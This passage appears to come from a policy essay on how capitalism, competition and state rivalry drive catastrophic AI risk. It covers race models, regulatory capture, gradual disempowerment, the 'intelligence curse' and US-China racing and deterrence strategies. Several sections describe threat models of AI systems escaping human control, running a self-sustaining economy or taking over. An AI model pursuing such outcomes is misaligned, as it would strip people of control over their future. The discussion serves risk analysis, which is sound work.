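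Safety advocates have said similar things. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on Twitter that capitalism based on economies of scale is "by nature, anti-democratic". Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a policy research group, told Lovely that anyone worried about capitalism today should worry more about an economy run by AI systems trained to maximise profit. Cotra told him that a perfectly efficient market would have no place for humans, who are inefficient at making money. But these are a tweet and two messages to a journalist, and Cotra's own story about Magma has no investors or displaced workers.

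Modellers usually reply that a payoff can represent anything that affects a developer's choice. That is a fair reply when the question is how a race unfolds, but not when the question is what would happen if the race stopped. A team without rivals would be fully safe in Armstrong's game, but a company without rivals would still have a reason to hurry if its investors had put in tens of billions of dollars and wanted a return.

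### The Soviet comparison

When Lovely posted about his article online, a reader objected that the danger isn't unique to capitalism. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its economy on research and development than the United States did. It was not obviously more careful. Anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. The reader added that in China today the state's desire for security, control and growth drives AI more than the market does.

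Lovely replied that he had described the world as it is and had claimed little about how another system would behave. The philosopher David Chalmers had told him that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build AGI. But Lovely thought it mattered that the leading developers were all corporations. A company that automates its work cuts its costs and keeps the savings. A government might gain growth and military power, but it would also risk unrest and lose popularity, so it has more reason to hesitate. He also thought governments were more likely than companies to pay to prevent a disaster that would hurt the wider public.

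Another participant gave a reason to expect faster AI development under capitalism. Progress depends on buying huge numbers of computer chips, and private owners will buy them if they expect a profit. Officials in a planned economy could spend a fifth of national income on chips, but would gain little from it personally. This participant mostly saw the difference as a point in capitalism's favour. The original objector agreed that capitalism probably speeds up AI development, but doubted that the effect was large enough to make the economic system the main thing to study.

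Lovely's argument requires only that a company will usually take more risk than a government would in its place. The Soviet examples don't test this because they include no company to compare with. They do disprove the stronger claim that people take reckless risks with technology only under capitalism, but Lovely didn't make that claim.

Nuclear power allows a rough comparison of private and state ownership. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation, and the plant's private owner answered to a federal regulator and, afterwards, to inspectors from the rest of its industry. The Soviet state owned Chernobyl, and victims of the accident there could neither sue the operator nor vote out the government. Two accidents at reactors of different designs can't show which system is safer, but they make it plausible that an owner's accountability to the people it could harm matters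 more for safety than whether the owner is public or private.

Lovely later moved somewhat closer to his critic's view. He told Robinson that capitalist competition had caused many of the recent dangerous practices, but that the deeper cause was competition in general, which he found more frightening between states. A. Nobody reached a similar position. When a commenter pointed out that separate nations would race even without capitalism, A. Nobody agreed, and said elsewhere in the discussion that socialist countries could have built AGI too, but probably more slowly. The remaining dispute is over how much speed and carelessness capitalism adds, which none of them estimated.

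### Which reforms would lower the risk

Reforms aimed at capitalism could make the world fairer without making a catastrophe less likely. The models in earlier sections give some idea of when such reforms would also reduce that risk, though their figures are only illustrative.

Breaking up the leading developers would spread power more widely, but it could make a race more dangerous, because extra teams usually raise the chance of disaster in the race game. O'Reilly prefers rules that make different companies' systems work together, so that customers can switch easily. A developer that came second would then keep more of its business and have less to fear from losing. If such a rule cut enmity from 0.4 to 0.25 in a race with a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. But open standards may also help followers catch up. If that halved the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety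 would fall to 0.4, lower than before the reform.

Supporters of antitrust can reply that smaller companies would have less money and influence with which to fight safety laws. The race game can't represent this effect because it leaves out lobbying. If antitrust made it possible to pass a strict law on testing, the law might reduce the risk by more than the extra rivals raised it.

Public ownership removes shareholders, but the new owner may also ignore some of the harm. In the earlier example of a $1,000 billion accident, a private company counted only the $40 billion it expected to lose. Suppose the US government takes over the company, which has no rivals, and counts only harm to Americans. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so if the damage falls evenly on everyone, the government also counts $40 billion and makes the same choice as the company. If the damage is proportional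 to economic output, about a quarter of it falls on the United States, and the government counts about $250 billion.

| Who decides | Harm counted ($ billion) | Safety spending ($ billion) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | 40 | 1 | 5% |
| US government, harm spread by population | 40 | 1 | 5% |
| US government, harm spread by output | 250 | 4 | 2% |
| An owner that counts everyone | 1,000 | 9 | 1% |

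A government that didn't answer to its own citizens could take even less of the harm to others into account than the company does. Sanders and Schneier praise Apertus because its developers used licensed data, public computers and hydropower, but those choices don't show whether a public owner would be more careful with a model that was both dangerous and valuable.

Redistribution would do most to reduce the harms that Chiang has in mind, such as lost jobs. Its effect on a race depends on how much developers care about the recipients. The windfall clause makes a race safer only if firms place some value on the donations even when a rival makes them. A tax would not make the race safer if firms did not care how the government spent the money. It would reduce what the winner and the loser receive by the same proportion, so winning would be as tempting as before.

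Redistribution could also affect the risk through politics. If Butterick is right that people without economic value lose their influence, secure incomes might help voters stand up to AI companies. A safety net that depended on AI profits could have the opposite effect, since every voter would lose money when the government stopped a release.

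## The claim that warnings about AI risk serve the companies

Companies may also gain political influence from the way people talk about AI's dangers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and ignored harms the industry was already causing. Some critics add that such warnings help the companies, because saying a technology might end the world makes it sound powerful.

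### How a warning could pay

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists the ways critics think warnings about AI risk benefit the companies. Calling a technology dangerous implies that it works, which is good publicity. It may also attract investors, and engineers who want to do important work. Frightened officials may turn for advice to the few people who seem to understand AI, many of whom work for the companies. The warnings also draw attention away from copyright, surveillance and low pay.

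The list includes two opposite ways for a company to gain from regulation. A large company can lobby for strict laws, which can protect it from small rivals. A compliance cost of $50 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but half the revenue of a company with sales of $100 million. Alternatively, a company can lobby for narrow laws that cover only future systems that might threaten humanity, and so look responsible while its current products stay unregulated.

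Bristow and his co-authors collected these points from sources such as editorials, journalism and blog posts, and didn't measure any of the benefits. They think academics and campaigners can promote corporate interests without meaning to, and they don't accuse everyone who warns about AI of bad faith.

Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, worries that the word "safety" can help companies by giving exploitative AI "a veneer of safety". For instance, a model that refuses to help with weapons could pass a safety test and still discriminate against job applicants.

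### The distraction argument in premises

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) turns part of this case into a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and the second is that if it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today. The conclusion that it does distract them follows from these premises, so the argument depends on whether they are true. The table lists the four effects and summarises the paper's assessment of the premises.

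| Claimed effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract from present harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes | No evidence | Not necessarily |
| Executives dominate policy debates and favour self-regulation | Partly | Probably not | Possibly |
| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Limited evidence | Probably not | To some extent |
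| Politicians focus on future AI | Mostly not | Evidence suggests not | In principle |

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and his co-authors think ChatGPT explains this growth better than warnings about AI risk do. On their account, ChatGPT attracted the investors, and the rush that followed led to the warnings. They also point out that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates by playing risks down. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

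They reject most of the second premise too, because attention to one risk can increase attention to others. They cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics grew or held steady as talk of extinction spread. But they concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this achieves little.

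The paper is convincing on investment, where critics have shown only that the money and the warnings came at the same time. Its evidence on attention is weaker, since interest in present harms might have grown faster without talk of extinction. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter. Even if the warnings distract nobody, companies could still gain investors, recruits or favourable laws from them.

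### Safety policies as lobbying

Several AI developers publish safety policies, which set out the tests and precautions they intend to apply to more capable models. Some people who want stronger AI safety laws argue that lawmakers should treat these policies as corporate lobbying.

The argument starts with the cost of computing power. Training a leading model takes so much of it that only large technology companies and other profit-seeking investors can pay. These funders can take their money elsewhere if a developer puts safety ahead of returns, so even a developer with sincere founders has to act like any other profit-seeking company. Such a company won't keep paying a policy team whose proposals would reduce its profits.

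The safety policy is voluntary, and managers can drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Until then, it may persuade lawmakers that they don't need to act, or give them a first draft of a law that suits the company. The advocates make an exception for technical safety research, because companies also want products that work reliably.

The argument is right that a voluntary policy lasts only as long as management wants it to. It is less persuasive about investors, because the rise in Anthropic's share price after its delays suggests that they don't always punish caution. And if both opposing and supporting a law count as lobbying for profit, the theory doesn't predict which a company will do. A better test is whether a company supports rules that would cost it more than they would cost its rivals.

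### What policy experts saw in 2024

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to serve its own interests. In the classic version, which the economist George Stigler described in 1971, established companies support strict rules, such as licences, to keep newcomers out. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a broader definition that includes weak rules. They count industry influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest. Some influence is useful, because companies often know things that regulators need to know.

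That knowledge also makes AI policy easy to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance look for expertise, and that the dominant companies that supply it have their own interests.

Wei's team held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with experts in the United States. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers. The team did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

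Most didn't think companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about the industry's influence. The majority feared capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One, an economist, said barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. The $50 million compliance cost in the earlier example would add only 5% to such a bill, though it could still ruin a smaller company that wasn't trying to train a leading model.

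The other, a think tank executive, said that developers weren't trying to keep competitors out because they hadn't yet turned AI into a commercial success. That reason no longer applies, since Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It predicts that other groups, including lawyers and the healthcare industry, will try to influence an AI regulator as well.

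Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews said that companies influence policy by setting the agenda. Some of this was the opposite of advertising through fear. Companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, and executives who opposed rules claimed that the engineers who build AI aren't afraid of it. But the experts also said that companies were setting the agenda for regulation by publishing safety policies such as Anthropic's, and this supports the lobbying argument.

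A policy analyst thought some companies that ask for regulation might sincerely want to protect public health and safety. A former congressional staffer suspected instead that large companies ask for it to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to match them.

The study records what a small group of experts believed in early 2024, and its list of mechanisms may have prompted some of their answers. It also cites a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. The count shows how much companies cared about the rules, but not which rules they wanted. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are more alarmed and describe the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

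### Warnings that cost something

Marketing can't explain warnings from people who have no AI products to sell. Academics and members of civil society groups joined executives in signing a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Some staff who resigned from AI developers have also warned about the technology they helped build.

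Some people who warn about AI risk say that their employers tried to keep them quiet. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. If the complaint was accurate, OpenAI didn't treat every warning as useful publicity. Companies may still benefit from some warnings, since even a professor's sincere warning can make a product sound powerful.

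Anthropic is a harder case, because it sells the technology it warns about. However, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company told investors in the October 2026 prospectus for its initial public offering that its positions on AI regulation and safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It said the consequences could include investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions. It also said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy and backing political groups.

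The prospectus doesn't name President Trump, but he and his AI adviser, David Sacks, were hostile to Anthropic. By September 2025 Sacks saw the company as one of the "AI doomers" slowing progress through regulation, according to a Wall Street Journal profile cited in TechRepublic's *Anthropic Distances Itself From Trump Administration*. A year later, Trump mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel". In February 2026 Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. He did so after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so his order is better evidence that a company can suffer for refusing a customer than for warning about catastrophe.

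The prospectus is also weaker evidence than it seems. Companies have to disclose risks before they sell shares, and long lists are common, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company loses little by listing one more risk, and the disclosure may protect it if shareholders later sue. The passage shows that Anthropic considered a backlash plausible, but not that its warnings have hurt the company more than they helped it.

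A prospectus is a good place to look for marketing because its readers are deciding whether to invest. Anthropic's founders write in their letter to shareholders that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself" and that anything so powerful can do harm as well as good, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This is the mixture of power and danger that critics describe. But thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in it and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. If so, Anthropic doesn't seem to have expected that frightening investors would help sell its shares.

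Critics called Anthropic's 2026 proposals for an industry slowdown marketing or a strategic retreat. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. A company might take this position because it believes its own warnings and thinks slowing down alone could hand the lead to a less careful rival, or because it is struggling to keep up and wants its rivals to wait.

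### Whether the motive matters

A company can profit from a warning that is true. A firm that sells smoke alarms, for example, has a reason to warn people about house fires, which are a real danger. But a company's motive affects how much its warning should change a listener's beliefs.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that its developer would issue a warning 90% of the time if it were. If the developer would be just as likely to warn about a safe model, because warnings are good for business, then hearing a warning should leave that person's estimate at 10%. If it would warn about a safe model only 30% of the time, the estimate should rise to 25%. If warnings hurt the developer so much that it would do so only 5% of the time, the estimate should rise to 67%. Even in the first case, the marketing motive is no reason to go below 10%. The person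 just has to look for other evidence, such as tests by people the developer doesn't pay.

If a commercial motive were enough to refute a claim, it would refute dismissals of the danger as well as warnings about it. Nick Clegg expressed scepticism about predictions of AI's future capabilities while he was Meta's president of global affairs, and Gomez has criticised the focus on existential risk while running Cohere. Both companies might save money if governments shared these views. A LessWrong page, *reverse regulatory capture*, describes companies that accuse others of capture to avoid regulation. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some of these accusations.

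Motives matter more when deciding who should write the rules. In the earlier example of a $1,000 billion accident, the company spent only $1 billion on safety because most of the damage would fall on others, while the best level for society was $9 billion. If a government asked this company to draft a minimum standard, the company could be completely honest about the danger and still propose $1 billion, because that level suits it. It might propose more if the extra cost would drive out a smaller rival, but it would have no reason to stop at the level best for the public.

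Officials can use what a company knows without letting it choose the standard, but only if they can check what it tells them. Wei's team recommends building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding AI research independently of the industry, and giving civil society groups more access to policymakers. Keeping experts in government may be difficult. One think tank expert the team interviewed expected companies to compete to hire the officials who write the first AI rules.

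## Gradual disempowerment and other models in which competition drives the outcome

In a structural model, competition determines the outcome whatever the individual actors intend. Suppose that firms that let AI make most of their decisions produce 10% of an industry's output and grow by 20% a year, while more cautious firms grow by 5%. After 17 years the AI-run firms produce more than half of the output, and after 33 years about 90%, even if no manager changes their mind about how much to let AI decide.

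*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system seizes power and AI improves only gradually. On this account, economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because none of them could work without people. This dependence on human work may matter more than visible controls such as voting and boycotts, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

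### An economy that needs fewer workers

Wages equal about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending equals about 70%. Companies therefore have to make things that people want, and pay people to make them. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved to more complex ones. AI might take over those too. Wages would then fall, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make things for them.

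Firms have several reasons to replace people with AI. Copying an AI system costs little, and so far employers pay no minimum wage or payroll tax for it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives employers one more reason to automate.

People could feel prosperous while losing economic influence. Suppose people start with 90% of all spending power and AI-run businesses with 10%, and the businesses reinvest their income instead of paying it to human owners. If people's income grows by 2% a year and the businesses' by 20%, then after 20 years people are almost 50% richer, but their share of spending has fallen to 26%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

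Relative disempowerment can turn into absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, because land and energy are limited. If land goes to buyers in proportion to what they spend, people's share of land also falls from 90% to 26%. Food and housing could become harder to afford while entertainment gets cheaper.

Workers might not be able to tell from their wages that they are about to lose their bargaining power. In a simplified projection in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers would get a pay rise shortly before the loss.

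### A state that needs fewer citizens

Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work suggesting that this dependence helped produce public education and wider voting rights, because states needed skilled workers and willing armies. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

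AI could weaken each of these ties. If most tax comes from AI companies, a government loses less money when its citizens are poor or badly educated. Automated surveillance and weapons reduce its need for loyal police and soldiers, and may let it stop a protest before it starts. AI systems that draft and interpret laws could make them too complicated to challenge without another AI system. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass and how to write them.

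Governments also compete. A state that keeps human soldiers and administrators may fall behind one that automates their work, so a leader who values human control could still feel forced to give it up.

The paper makes a similar argument about culture. Harmful ideologies have always needed living believers, which limits the damage they can do to the people who hold them. If AI systems can also spread ideas, that limit weakens.

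### When one institution can't rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy institution to correct a failing one moves the problem instead of solving it. For example, voters could tell the government to tax AI companies and share the money, but citizens who live on state payments would lose their economic power over the government, and it would gain economic power over them. Asking the state to protect culture from AI has the same drawback, because it lets officials decide what people may say.

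Companies can also shape the laws and public attitudes that are supposed to constrain them, as tobacco companies used their profits to do for decades. AI companies can influence public opinion more directly, since most of the largest social media sites belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI.

Still, governments did eventually restrict smoking, so the tobacco example also shows that checks on an industry can recover after the industry has captured them. But the voters who wanted those restrictions were also workers and taxpayers, and Kulveit worries about a time when most voters no longer work or pay taxes.

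### Earlier versions of the argument

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, describes a trap that arises when rivals compete hard for one thing. Anyone who sacrifices some other value to get more of it will prosper, and the rest must copy them or disappear. In one example, a coffee plantation has to make coffee that customers like and offer wages that workers will accept. If a robot can pick coffee more cheaply, the plantation no longer has to satisfy the workers. Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination have kept such traps from ruining everything, and that technology could remove the first three.

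Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that this is too pessimistic because Alexander seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, when even 95% would change the result. Suppose "95% selfish" means giving a stranger's loss 5% of the weight of one's own. A fish farmer who could save 1,000 neighbours $10 each by buying a $100 filter would value their $10,000 saving at $500, and so would buy it. Even slight concern for others can change a decision when the harm falls on many people. But if the $100 makes the farmer's fish too expensive to sell, the farm closes and a less generous one replaces it. The objection is therefore strongest where competitors have some profit to spare.

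In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe gave competition a narrower role. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise his view, economic and military competition limits what happens on a large scale, but anyone can make an uncompetitive choice locally and for a while. On this view, people at one company can make free choices in a given year, even though what remains after a century is what survived competition.

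In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) describe how the process could end in extinction. People set up companies that run themselves, perhaps to make finance or supply chains more efficient. Other automated companies take over mining, oil drilling and forestry, which supply raw materials. Once some group of these companies can maintain and expand itself without people, it no longer needs anything from humans. Its use of resources and its waste could then make the planet unlivable, although no single person or company decided to build such an economy.

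This scenario requires machines to run a complete economy, including the physical parts, whereas in Kulveit's version people can lose most of their influence well before that. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Critch wrote in 2024 that he saw an additional 50% chance of humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. That figure is a personal judgement, and most of the other authors here give no number.

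### AI revenue as oil revenue

Kulveit's argument about taxes has a precedent in countries that depend on oil revenue. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, bases its case on this comparison. Countries rich in natural resources often have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One cause is that a government funded by oil doesn't need productive citizens.

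According to the essays, powerful organisations look after people because people earn them money and because people can threaten their hold on power. Schooling illustrates the first reason. Suppose an extra year of school costs the government $15,000 and raises a person's earnings by $4,000 a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $48,000, ignoring interest. If AI does most of the valuable work and the extra year raises earnings by only $1,000 a year, the government gets back $12,000 and loses money. It might still pay for the extra year to win votes, but its only reason would then be that people can threaten its hold on power.

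Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in this respect. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and they still need people to guard the wells and run the ministries. Companies might not need ordinary customers either, because owners of AI, land, energy and factories could trade with each other to pursue their own projects, such as settling Mars.

The essays acknowledge that the evidence from oil states is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country from the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which pushed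 Oman's rulers to share the money.

Drago and Laine doubt that this would work with AI. Rulers who share wealth because they fear a revolt can stop when the fear passes, and automated surveillance and drones could make a revolt hopeless.

Norway is a harder case for the essays. Oil supplies about 30% of its government's revenue, yet the country has a savings fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen and one of the world's highest standards of living. A study that the essays cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The essays reply that few countries have institutions as good as Norway's, and that freedom has declined worldwide for 19 years in a row. This is a fair warning about most countries, but it is less convincing as a prediction for established democracies, which the study found to be resistant.

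The comparison also assumes that a few companies can keep charging far more for AI than it costs to run. If many companies sold similar models, competition would lower the price and pass much of the gain to customers. The large profits might then go to the owners of the chips, energy and land.

Readers often took Laine's earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, to be about inequality between rich and poor. Laine added a note saying that the main point was society's weaker incentive to care about humans at all. Drago and Laine nevertheless expect people to stay in charge of the powerful organisations, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to the possibility that even the owners lose control, because AI systems make decisions too quickly and in too much detail for the owners to follow.

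### An economy that aims at growth

In the previous models, competition drives the outcome. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* attributes the outcome more to the pursuit of endless growth. It argues that a society with that goal will train AI to pursue growth too, and that a very capable system might treat people as resources.

As an alternative, the article proposes satisficing, which means seeking enough of several things instead of as much as possible of one. For example, a planner might accept any policy that gives everyone enough food, health care and energy while keeping pollution below set limits. Once a policy meets these conditions, the planner has no reason to push production further. The article recommends capping data centres' energy use, taxing environmental damage, and turning the main AI developers into non-profit or publicly owned bodies. It also recommends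 specialised tools over AI agents that act by themselves.

The argument is weakest where it infers the AI's goal from the economy's. A company that wants to grow may train a model to write code or answer questions, and that training need not give the model the goal of growth. However, the danger that a company releases a profitable but unsafe system doesn't depend on this inference, and limits on computing power could reduce that danger.

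Competition is also a problem for the proposal, because in Kulveit's model a country that decided it had enough would risk losing power to countries that kept growing. A treaty might prevent that, but then much of the protection would come from the treaty rather than from the country's decision, and countries that still wanted growth could sign it too.

### Few developers, many employers

Selection requires many competitors or a long time. Suppose one competitor taking a profitable but dangerous step is enough to cause the harm, and each competitor independently has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all refuse is 51% with three competitors and about two in ten billion with 100.

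A structural model therefore predicts the choices of the thousands of employers who will decide whether to replace their staff better than it predicts those of the handful of developers. With three developers, one founder's character or one board vote can change the result. Developers can also influence one another, so their choices aren't really independent. Those choices also limit employers, who can't buy what developers refuse to sell.

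Dafoe's point about time is the natural reply. A careful developer can refuse only until someone else catches up, which Amodei estimates would rarely take more than a few months. That could be long enough for a government to pass an emergency rule, but probably not for a society to work out how people should live without jobs.

### Whether bargaining power would really vanish

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that many economists expect AI to affect jobs much as earlier technologies did, destroying some and creating others. It attributes much of the disagreement over AI's economic effects to different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. AI researchers tend to assume that it will match people at almost everything, and economists mostly don't. So an economist who expects new jobs to appear may not be disputing what would happen if AI could do those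 jobs too.

A worker's bargaining power is roughly what the employer would lose if the worker left. If someone produces $100,000 of value a year and the best replacement would produce $60,000 at the same cost, the employer can afford to pay up to $40,000 more to keep them. If an AI system would produce $95,000 at the same cost, that amount falls to $5,000. It need not fall to zero, because computing power may stay expensive and customers may insist on a human for some jobs.

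*The Intelligence Curse* argues, for example, that parents will probably still want human teachers, but that this doesn't help teachers if the parents have lost their income and the government no longer gains from funding schools. This argument works if nearly everyone loses their income. But if many people own shares or receive a pension, they can go on paying teachers, who can then pay others.

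Pensioners are also a partial counterexample to the theory. They produce little, yet democracies pay them large sums, in part because they vote. Kulveit could answer that pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who expect to grow old themselves, and that no society has yet tested what happens when almost nobody is needed. That is true, but without such a test, the theory's central prediction rests on analogies such as oil states.

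Whether people act in time depends on what they notice. Voters and workers have not yet lost their leverage, and could use it to pass laws on taxes or the ownership of AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that it is still possible to intervene, but fear that companies will use their growing wealth to oppose such laws and that each new use of AI will look worthwhile on its own. They suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Early laws would also have to last. A right that workers win while employers need them is easier to take away once employers no longer do, and Norway's example suggests that courts, a free press and honest officials have to be in place before the new wealth arrives.

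Drago and Laine respond to three versions of the hope that AI will end the competition itself. They argue that abundance would soften the effects, but rich countries still compete, and people without power would depend on the goodwill of others. A single company or country might take over the world and rule kindly, but nobody could correct it if it became corrupt. Drago and Laine welcome new technology that might help people coordinate, but they expect AI to replace workers first.

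### Remedies that pull in opposite directions

| Source | How people lose influence | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Rivals give up every value that doesn't help them win | A powerful "Gardener" that acts on human values |
| Critch and Krueger | Automated companies no longer need to trade with people | Coordination that keeps people economically relevant |
| Kulveit and colleagues | The economy, the state and culture all stop depending on people | Limits and taxes on AI, stronger democracy, international agreements |
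| *The Intelligence Curse* | Governments and companies no longer earn money from people | Protection against catastrophes, widely shared AI, stronger democracy |
| *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | The economy pursues growth instead of human needs | Resource caps and a change of ownership |

Alexander's Gardener would end harmful competition by putting one authority above it. Drago and Laine think centralising AI is the most likely way to bring about the intelligence curse, and cite Stalin as an example of what can happen when a supposedly temporary concentration of power has no reason to end. They want companies to build AI that makes workers more productive, so that people stay useful for longer and can acquire a share of the AI economy before their labour loses its value.

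Spreading AI widely has a drawback, as adding teams usually does in the race game. In the example above, the chance that all developers refuse a dangerous step falls from 51% with three developers to about 1% with 20. Drago and Laine propose building defences first, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring sewage for new diseases and using AI to rewrite insecure software. They also argue that if AI improves gradually, it would be harder for a system that escaped control to take over a world where many others had capable AI. They accept that if AI improves very quickly, the priority is to prevent anyone from creating such a system.

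Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They regard limits on AI as temporary measures, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it. Requiring a human to approve each important decision, for instance, may lead to people approving everything without reviewing it. Such rules also need to cover most of the world, because if only some countries adopt them, the strongest economies could be those where people have the least power.

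## How analyses model the governments of the United States and China

Rules that cover most of the world would need the support of the United States and China, so it matters what each government wants from advanced AI. Three models address this question for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. All three assume that a government cares above all about its country's survival, but they differ on whether racing to build it makes survival more likely.

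### Racing for a decisive lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for racing to build superintelligence, because the first country to build it could defeat any country without it. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligent researchers could produce decades of military progress in a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

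*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) rejects the case for racing but illustrates its logic with a numerical example. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence now, with a 10% chance of losing control of it and destroying humanity. If it waits, there is a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence instead. Suppose also that the US government regards being at China's mercy as no better than destruction, which would be an enmity of 1 in the race game. Building then carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for waiting, so the government builds.

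To accept this argument, American leaders have to believe that China will compete seriously, that the lead will be decisive and that they can probably control what they build. On the first point, Aschenbrenner notes that China added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He also thinks China could easily steal American companies' main technical secrets.

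He doesn't want the United States to develop AI at full speed all the time. With a two-year lead, it could spend six months on safety at a critical moment, but with a two-month lead it could spare no time. Once its victory was certain, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting safety rules. He thinks an earlier treaty would collapse, because if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, either country could gain that lead through a secret programme. The United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of weapons, so a secret programme to build more would have changed little.

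The weakest part of the argument is that it depends on China letting the United States win. If Chinese leaders share these beliefs, they have a strong reason to attack the American project before it succeeds, and Aschenbrenner concedes in a footnote that the incentive will be big. If building in the example above also carried a 15% chance of a ruinous war, its total risk would rise to 23.5%, which is higher than the 20% risk from waiting.

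### Deterring a bid for dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a government would rather sabotage a rival's superintelligence project than let it finish. If the rival controls its superintelligence, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. In their model, each side can foresee this sabotage, so neither tries for dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

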